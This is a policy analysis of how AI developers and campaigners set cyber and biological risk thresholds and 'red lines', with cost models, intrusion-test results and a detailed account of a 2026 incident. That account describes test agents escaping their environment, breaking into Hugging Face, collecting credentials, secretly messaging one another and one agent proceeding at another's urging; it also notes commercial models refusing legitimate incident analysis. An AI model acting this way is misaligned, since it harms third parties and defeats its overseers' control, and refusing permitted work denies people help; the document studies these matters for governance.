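Such disputes are hard to settle because the standard for safeguards is so loose. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is almost meaningless, since it could apply to any level of dangerous capability. Astra's release supports this objection, because OpenAI justified releasing a Critical model with the same phrase it uses for High ones. Even without its further layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set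 of hacking requests designed to get round its refusals, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it took steps to block. These are improvements, but OpenAI's public summary doesn't estimate the remaining risk or give a level of risk at which OpenAI would have withheld Astra.

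## The case for deriving capability thresholds from a stated level of harm

Setting a risk threshold makes a company state how much risk would keep a model off the market. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues at GovAI recommended that AI developers set this threshold first and use it to help decide which abilities call for safeguards. Developers would then make most decisions about particular models by comparing them with the resulting capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they judge a plant by its estimated frequency of core damage instead of by deaths.

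### From expected deaths to a test score

In the earlier invented hospital example, criminals attempt 40 ransomware attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, each success causes three deaths, and the limit is five added deaths a year. If access to a new model raises the criminals' success rate to p, it adds 40 × (p − 0.05) × 3 deaths a year, which equals five when p is about 9.2 percent. The capability threshold is therefore the level of hacking ability at which criminals would succeed about 9.2 percent of the time. Experts would have to estimate which score on a hacking test corresponds to that level. The developer could then compare each new model's score with that one, without estimating deaths again.

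Koessler and colleagues prefer to use a stated level of harm indirectly, to set capability thresholds, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk estimates also require knowledge that is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

The paper still recommends setting a limit on risk, because capability thresholds set without one may allow far more risk in one area than in another. If a company measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can put its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. A limit also lets companies find better safeguards, so regulators needn't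 prescribe measures that may soon be out of date. When the paper appeared, developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the capability can't get access to the model.

The same limit gives a company a reason to underestimate risk, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack. They also conclude that, for now, the limit should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might find that one of its thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability has large benefits. That is reasonable when estimates are this poor, but it also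 lets a company set the limit aside whenever keeping to it would be expensive.

### Choosing the limit

A risk threshold can cap the frequency of one kind of accident. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A limit on expected deaths alone treats one death every year the same as 1,000 deaths once every 1,000 years, so many regulators set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

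Whoever writes the limit has to decide which harms count towards it. The American space industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and the blast. It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. A limit that counts only harm within 12 months might miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could include damage by criminals who use a model but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

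Other industries' standards are little help in choosing an acceptable likelihood of harm, because they vary so widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a likelihood of one in a million a year. The Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues think AI's harms may need to be weighed against its own benefits, which may not resemble those of any other industry. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to do this.

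Cyberattacks already happen without AI, so the limit should usually apply to the increase in harm that AI causes. But it isn't clear whether to measure that increase against a world without AI or against today's world, in which criminals already have other companies' models. If the comparison also includes models that a company expects its rivals to release, every company can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

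### The price of a model that can hack

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this reasoning to real models. They want a minimum standard that all the leading companies would share and that outsiders could compare. For each kind of cyberattack, they use the same multiplication as in the hospital example:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

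For each of ten kinds of attack, they subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They then add up the results and multiply the total by a number that reflects how widely the developer releases the model. That number is 1 for a public online service.

The paper's estimate of the cost of cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year. It comes from an earlier study that combined surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with figures for spending on cyber defence. The study's 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime.

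The model in the example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Take ransomware against large companies. Without AI, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. AI adds 10 percent more attempts, and 60 percent of these succeed. That makes 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion of added harm. Grouped by type of attack, the totals are:

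| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by public access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
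| Disruption of critical infrastructure, and attacks on a national scale | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For comparison, Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion, the figure in California's law. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. Their estimates for different kinds of release are:

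| Release | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Staff only | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Vetting users stops some attackers better than others, because a petty criminal would rarely pass an identity check, while a foreign intelligence agency could pose as an ordinary customer.

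### How much weight the numbers can bear

The paper acknowledges that nearly all of these inputs are guesses. It chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion, and it has no source for the exposure numbers. So the finding that vetted access would be safe enough is a target. A company would have to show, with data on false identities, stolen accounts and jailbreaks, that its checks shut out as many attackers as the paper assumes.

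The calculation also assumes that AI adds new attempts but doesn't help existing criminals. If it raised everybody's success rate against large companies from 50 to 60 percent, the ransomware in the example would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Other assumptions raise the total. Anterola and colleagues leave out any benefit to defenders, who may be best placed to use AI against phishing and other common attacks. They also take the 60 percent success rate directly from a simulated intrusion. They get only 8.4 percent when they multiply estimates for the separate steps of such an attack, and they don't explain the difference.

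They are most confident that public access adds more than $1 billion a year, because this holds whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. It also holds if AI helps defenders cancel out all the added harm from the common attacks, which would leave $18.25 billion. But if defenders did that, the right success rate was 8.4 percent, and cybercrime cost $100 billion, the added harm would be about $0.55 billion. The model would have to overstate the harm on all three points for this to happen, so the conclusion is fairly robust within the model, though less certain than varying each assumption alone suggests.

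A more basic problem is that the $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Almost three-quarters of that total comes from common crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. Anterola and colleagues say they use the legal figure only as an order of magnitude, but the choice of unit still matters a great deal. Only the last row of the first table includes attacks that cost over $1 billion on average, and by the paper's own inputs AI would add one successful attack of that kind about every 380 years. The model is therefore 68 times over the limit if the limit applies to yearly harm, but it adds very little to the risk that lawmakers had in mind if the limit applies to single incidents.

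The low figure for the worst attacks depends on a guess that Mythos Preview would mostly attract unskilled newcomers to such attacks, who nearly always fail. An estimate for OpenAI's Astra, which found and used unknown flaws in a browser a few months later, would need a different assumption.

### A trigger at the first complete intrusion

Anterola and colleagues justify their capability threshold by a change they observed in what models can do, and they accept that it doesn't depend on these dollar figures. By their figures, a model that never completed the simulated intrusion would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. A strict limit of $1 billion would therefore put the threshold far lower, at some level of skill in writing fraudulent emails.

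In the test, an AI agent attacks a simulated corporate network and must complete 32 steps in order to take it over. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete intrusions is distinguishable from zero. These are the results with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete intrusions |
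|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Such a rule would have treated the two companies alike in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

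Anterola and colleagues didn't want the decision to depend on one lucky attempt, so they added a statistical rule. The tester calculates an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the model's true success rate. The model crosses the threshold when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

Requiring the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to be above zero is the same as requiring at least one success. With no successes, the lower end is zero. With one success, it is above zero however many attempts the tester makes, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a success rate of exactly zero. For one success in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 0.25 percent to 45 percent. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50, so the result depends heavily on the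 number of attempts as well as on the model.

A single success is still evidence of capability, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. If the aim is to catch any model that can ever do it, one success is enough and the statistics are unnecessary. To reduce the role of chance, the rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed, say, 5 percent, which takes three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would cross that line and GPT-5.5 would not. But the choice of 5 percent would have to be justified, and Anterola and colleagues chose zero to avoid that argument.

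Failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. The paper puts the success rates of the models that never finished below 5 percent, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate as high as 31 percent.

The computing budget has to be fixed because models get further when they can work for longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion. Without a fixed budget, a company could truthfully report that its model had failed while its competitor's had passed, when the only difference was how long each ran. The software that connects the model to its tools has to be fixed for the same reason. But attackers don't have to keep to the budget, and as computing gets cheaper they can afford more attempts than the test allows, so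 someone would have to revise the budget from time to time.

Two higher thresholds would follow this one, the first for finding unknown flaws without help and the second for breaking into well-defended targets. Both would also need revision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set, because people keep discovering new flaws and fixing old ones.

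### Google's wording and OpenAI's

Google DeepMind already defines its cyber threshold in terms of harm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the critical level if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The wording hasn't changed since version 3.0, from September 2025. OpenAI instead defines its High level by what a model can do.

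A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level but not Google's if it could run a whole attack by itself without helping attackers much. The reverse is possible too. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's definition requires the model to automate the work, although AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it can do that. Google's wording would cover that case.

But Google's framework gives no number for "severe", so nobody can calculate when a model has crossed the line. Google instead works out which abilities a model would need to cause severe harm and tests for those. It sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level so that staff can respond before a model reaches it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar process, but theirs starts with a stated amount of risk, which Google's lacks.

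Google also changes its baseline partway through the assessment. It first asks whether a model is dangerous relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is just as capable and less well protected, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That is true of one release, but Koessler and colleagues warn that the same reasoning could make every company reckless. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

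In April 2026, Google also added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It has a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against both the critical and the tracked levels for these weapons.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the laws of California and the European Union. It divides cyber abilities into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical definitions from the older *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. The newer document defines severe harm using the figures in California's law, while the older one uses a financial limit more than a hundred times higher. If OpenAI had derived the capability thresholds from the harm, the stricter limit should have lowered them.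 They stayed where they were, which suggests that the harm figures explain why the thresholds exist but had little to do with where OpenAI set them.

### Why biology yields no number

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, as help for people with limited training or resources, so the main obstacle is a lack of data rather than disagreement over wording. Anterola and colleagues can't fill in any part of the equation. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts a year is effectively zero. Nobody has data on how often such an attempt succeeds from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical. Bank and insurance records will eventually show whether an estimate of phishing losses is poor, but there may never be any evidence to test an estimate for a biological attack.

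There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated intrusion. Existing tests mostly cover planning and technical knowledge, where models now do very well, and are less informative about practical laboratory work, production and delivery. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. An earlier study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the models of the time.

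Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and many simulations would be run to account for uncertainty in those estimates. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulations. The improvement would have to come at the stages that currently stop attackers, which mostly require materials or hands-on skill, so better planning alone wouldn't count.

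That last condition fits poorly with a method that starts from expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone makes one attempt a year, that a successful attack would kill a million people, and that the practical stages together succeed once in 1,000 tries. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 50 to 100 percent, the overall chance of success rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model has then added 500 expected deaths a year, even though the practical stages are as hard as before. A stated limit should settle whether to worry about such a small probability of such a large disaster. The practical stages may also get easier as laboratories automate more of their work and specialised AI tools help design biological molecules.

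For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a limit on speed rather than harm, because there is no precedent from which to model the harm. Under this limit, AI progress at a company must not run at five times its usual rate for three months. The limit comes from OpenAI's definition, which mentions "several months", and it produces the same gain as Anthropic's doubling over a year. Three months at five times the normal speed yields 15 months of progress, and a year at double speed yields 24 months, so each puts the company 12 months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's index of test scores, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. A limit on speed is easy to calculate, but it doesn't indicate how much harm anyone has agreed to accept.

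### What risk modellers still lack

In a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues explain why better data alone won't fix these estimates. Insurers can check a model of flood damage against years of floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the model is meant to prevent them. The workshop did not settle what other kind of evidence would be good enough.

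Participants also warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders chose, and there is no agreed way to tell when they have chosen enough. A total may be low only because they left out the most dangerous route. Setting a limit requires an estimate that the true risk is unlikely to exceed.

Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. The error can be large. Suppose an assessor thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of success at each of three steps, or weak, with a 10 percent chance at each. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 percent. But a strong model would complete all three steps 72.9 percent of the time and a weak one 0.1 percent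 of the time, so the correct overall probability is 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high. Including such links in a risk model takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten possible links between them and ten inputs have 45.

Google and Anterola and colleagues both use a world without AI as their baseline, which is also becoming harder to observe. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, fewer incidents will show what they could do without it. OpenAI avoids part of the problem in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, but that comparison becomes more hypothetical every year. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit people and measure how they perform with and without an AI model. Such trials could also test single steps of a risk model when nobody can test the whole.

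They also list a need for standard formats for reporting test results, tests built around particular scenarios, and a record of the assumptions behind each number, so that someone notices when an assumption stops being true. They recommend that several groups build separate models of the same risk. Two groups might disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That makes today's risk models more useful for deciding which safeguard to build first than for setting the test score at which a company should stop.

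## The case for forbidding conduct by AI systems

A conduct rule forbids an act, such as breaking into a computer without permission, whatever the consequences, so applying it doesn't require an estimate of how many people a model might kill. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent advocate of this approach. He and eight co-authors set it out in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. An AI system must avoid unacceptable behaviours even if they would help it fulfil a legitimate request. For example, an agent must not spy on people through webcams, however much that would help its user.

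The article lists nine possible red lines but doesn't advocate writing any particular one into law. They would forbid AI systems from copying themselves, breaking into computers, helping malicious people develop weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking people, posing as humans, defaming anyone, spying without authorisation, revealing private information or discriminating.

### What makes a good line

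Russell and his co-authors propose three tests for a red line. It should be clear, so that people can define and measure the behaviour it forbids. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable because it causes severe harm and offends widely shared norms. The line should also be universal, applying in the same way across places, situations and times.

Some of their own examples fall short. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows and intends. Countries differ in their defamation laws and in which groups they legally protect from discrimination. The rule against break-ins does better, but only because the word "unauthorized" exempts the security tests that companies pay for.

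The authors also want compliance to be difficult. If a developer could satisfy a rule by filtering a model's answers, the rule would do little to improve safety engineering. They hope rules that are hard to meet will push companies to design safe systems from the start instead of correcting harmful tendencies afterwards.

An earlier list came from scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines, but most of them limit something other than conduct:

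| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Ability |
| Power | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Conduct |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Uplift and conduct |
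| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability, defined by an outcome |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines | Ability |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mixes the two in the same way. Its examples of lines on behaviour include a ban on developing systems "capable of replicating" themselves without human authorisation. It also cites OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking as a behavioural line that the company has already begun to implement.

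If a rule said that no system may be *able* to carry out a serious cyberattack, OpenAI might break it by finishing the training of a model such as Astra. Under a rule against breaking into computers without permission, OpenAI could keep the model and let approved security teams use it, as long as the model attacked only what it had permission to attack.

### Acts, abilities and outcomes

A conduct rule is attractive mainly because it doesn't restrict a model for an ability it never misuses. A hospital's security team could keep using a model that a capability threshold might make unavailable.

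Conduct is also visible earlier than a forbidden outcome. An agent that copies itself to an outside server may do no immediate damage, but its operator can no longer be sure of shutting down every copy. Someone who sees the copying in the logs can respond before a disaster occurs.

Conduct rules are less useful against harms that consist of ordinary acts. If a model writes 10,000 friendly messages for a scammer, a rule may be unable to forbid any one of them without also forbidding normal correspondence. The wrongdoing lies in the scammer's purpose, which a use ban should address.

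### Where use bans fit

Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce bans on uses of AI mostly through penalties after the event, as with other laws on human behaviour. For rules on the conduct of AI systems, they would add design requirements before release, as regulators do for other technologies.

The Global Call's examples of uses to ban include giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and conducting mass surveillance. In these cases the AI system may work as its designers intended, and the fault lies with whoever chose to use it that way.

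Governments have made more progress on use bans than on conduct rules. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses, such as social scoring. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A company can also impose a use ban by contract. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Call's organisers, the company refused to lift those limits in early 2026.

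Some harms call for both a use ban and a conduct rule. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation as an example. A use ban forbids people to direct an AI system to imitate someone, and a conduct rule forbids the system to claim to be human. The use ban gives prosecutors a case against a fraudster, but it does not cover a system that starts deceiving people on its own.

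### Proof before release

Advocates of conduct rules want developers to show in advance that a system will obey them. The OECD post argues that fines can deter some harms, but that no later penalty could make up for an irreversible loss of human control. The Beijing scientists would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Russell and his co-authors suggest a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They would also build in safeguards, such as automatic shutdown, in case the argument is wrong.

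The most serious objection comes from the advocates themselves. The OECD post says that the developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Nobody understands how the models work well enough to predict what they will do. Even if somebody did, they would probably find that the models would cross the line, because the models learn by imitating people, and people do many of the forbidden things.

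Ordinary testing can't rule out frequent violations once a model is widely used. In a hypothetical example, a developer who gives a model a million tasks and sees no violation can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. If users set the model 100 million tasks a day, that still allows up to about 300 violations a day. The calculation also holds only if users behave like the testers, but people who write jailbreaks search for the rare prompt that works.

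The post replies that nuclear regulators set the required level of safety without waiting for a company to work out how to reach it. A developer that can't meet the standard has to redesign its product. It argues that the public shouldn't have to accept a risk of extinction because AI developers don't understand their own systems.

This is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but the nuclear precedent is less strict than a rule that an AI system must *never* do something. American regulators tolerate a low rate of core damage. A comparable rule for AI would have to set a tolerable rate of violations, which would raise some of the same difficulties as setting risk thresholds, although unauthorised break-ins are easier to count than expected deaths.

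Requiring strict proof would also undermine the main attraction of conduct rules. The surest way to prove that a model will never break into a computer is to show that it can't, but then the model is useless to the hospital's security team. A developer could instead leave the ability in place and try to prove that an outside control, such as a network the model can't leave, will hold. This is easier to prove, but such controls can also fail.

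### Where definitions blur

The Beijing red line on power-seeking is hard to apply. An agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job has gained a little power, and so has one that writes a persuasive answer. The OECD post suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition is more precise, but installing useful software might still meet it.

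The post's general remedy is to draw one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that definitely isn't. Experts then work through the cases in between until little doubt remains. Courts narrow vague laws in a similar way, though it can take them decades. Copying is easier to define, since a copy either exists or doesn't. Self-improvement is harder, because people already use AI tools to build new AI systems, and it isn't obvious how much human approval and assistance is enough.

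*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 25 AI researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 were split on whether red lines were a good response to the automation of AI research, though 20 of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

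One forecaster said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to represent. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare". Another, who had left such a company, described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". There was also a worry that a line might be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

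The study is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each one is. The authors chose 182 people to invite, partly through personal contacts, and only about one in seven took part. They also asked about a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a ban. But 17 participants expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. That would matter for any conduct rule, because the public wouldn't see what those systems did.

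### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an intruder got into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. Over a weekend they reached a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several of its services' credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and didn't know whose model was responsible.

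Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, though no human had directed them to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. One agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real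 infrastructure harm" but went ahead after another agent messaged it to go, while others refused to take part.

The dates support the claim that bad conduct shows up before serious harm. The agents were supposed to work separately, but one left a message for others on 12 May. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. A rule against secret messages between AI systems, like the one proposed at the London meeting in December 2025, would have given OpenAI a reason to stop in May, if somebody had the duty to enforce it.

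Hugging Face's response also shows a drawback of judging a request by its content. When its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own computers. A rule based on permission would have let them use the commercial models, though a model often can't verify whether the person asking has permission.

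### Which lines the agents crossed

| Line | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule against break-ins | Yes | The agents entered another company's systems without permission |
| Conduct rule against seeking power | Probably | They gained administrator access and collected credentials for later use |
| Capability threshold (OpenAI's Critical level) | Disputed | The answer depends on how severe the flaws were and how well defended the targets were |
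| Forbidden outcome (a cyber catastrophe) | No | Neither company reported deaths or enormous losses |
| Use ban | No | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| Risk threshold | Unclear | One incident doesn't establish a yearly rate of harm |

The argument at the time was mostly about the Critical level. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading, but pointed out that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI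 didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The agents' behaviour fits the other part of OpenAI's definition, about new kinds of attack, fairly well if Hugging Face counts as a hardened target. Whether or not the definition applies, the agents broke into a company's computers without permission, as OpenAI conceded in its first announcement. OpenAI later described their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. In November the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), an article about a warning from Russell, stated that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had "already crossed the line". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found evidence that its models, too, had breached real systems during tests.

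*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that some critics blame many such incidents on lapses in the developers' security rather than on the models. OpenAI also treated the break-in mainly as a security problem at first, but it came to see misaligned strategies as the cause, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Either better containment or better training would have prevented the break-in, and a conduct rule can hold the developer responsible for failing at either.

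However, the rule would have to apply during development. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a requirement to prove good conduct before release would not have covered it. The Beijing statement is stronger here because it would have governments prevent breaches by systems in development as well as by those in use.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. By early December, governments had not reached such an agreement.

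The campaign's timetable was less ambitious than its headline demand. The campaign suggested that countries endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could start negotiating a treaty. Even if everything had gone to plan, talks might have only been starting when the year ended.

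The organisers say they have engaged with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. The same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This overlap is a useful start, but people can agree that cyberattacks are dangerous and still disagree about which acts to forbid. The campaign doesn't endorse any specific red lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

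On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His deadline is almost eleven months after the Call's. The framework could also be a system for assessing and reporting risks, with no outright bans.

The organisers point out that countries have banned dangerous things before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the 1997 treaty against landmines went ahead without the largest military powers. An AI treaty without the United States and China, however, would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers are based. Both have shown some signs of interest. Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the Beijing scientists presented their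 red lines in 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their 2026 summit. The Beijing statement also proposes putting pressure on countries that stay out, by making access to global markets depend on whether a country's own rules meet the international standard, as judged by an international audit.

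## Can outsiders tell whether a line has been crossed?

An international audit like the one in the Beijing statement would need red lines that auditors could check. Each line has to be clear enough that two people with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Someone outside the company has to be able to detect that it has been crossed while there is still time to respond. They also have to be able to attribute the crossing to the model, because criminals can shut down a hospital with ransomware written without AI help.

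| | Is the line clear? | Can outsiders see a crossing in time? | Can they attribute it to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | Usually. Investigators can count deaths, though people may argue over "significant financial loss" | No. By the time outsiders see it, the harm has happened | Seldom. Attackers don't disclose which model they used or how much it helped |
| Capability threshold | Often not. Definitions rely on words such as "meaningful" and "many" | Only if the developer lets them in, since it holds the model and most of the results | Yes. The testers choose the model and run it themselves |
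| Conduct rule | For some acts. A break-in is clear, but power-seeking isn't | Sometimes. The act may come well before serious harm, but the evidence is in the developer's logs | Usually, if someone has the logs. The victim may see only an anonymous intruder |

To tell whether a ransomware attack on hospitals crossed a red line defined by outcomes, investigators would have to find out whether the attackers used an AI model, which one, and how much it added to what they could do without it. If the attackers ran a model with published weights on their own computers, no company has a record of what they asked it to do. A capability threshold doesn't require this investigation, but the company that wants to release the model holds most of the evidence.

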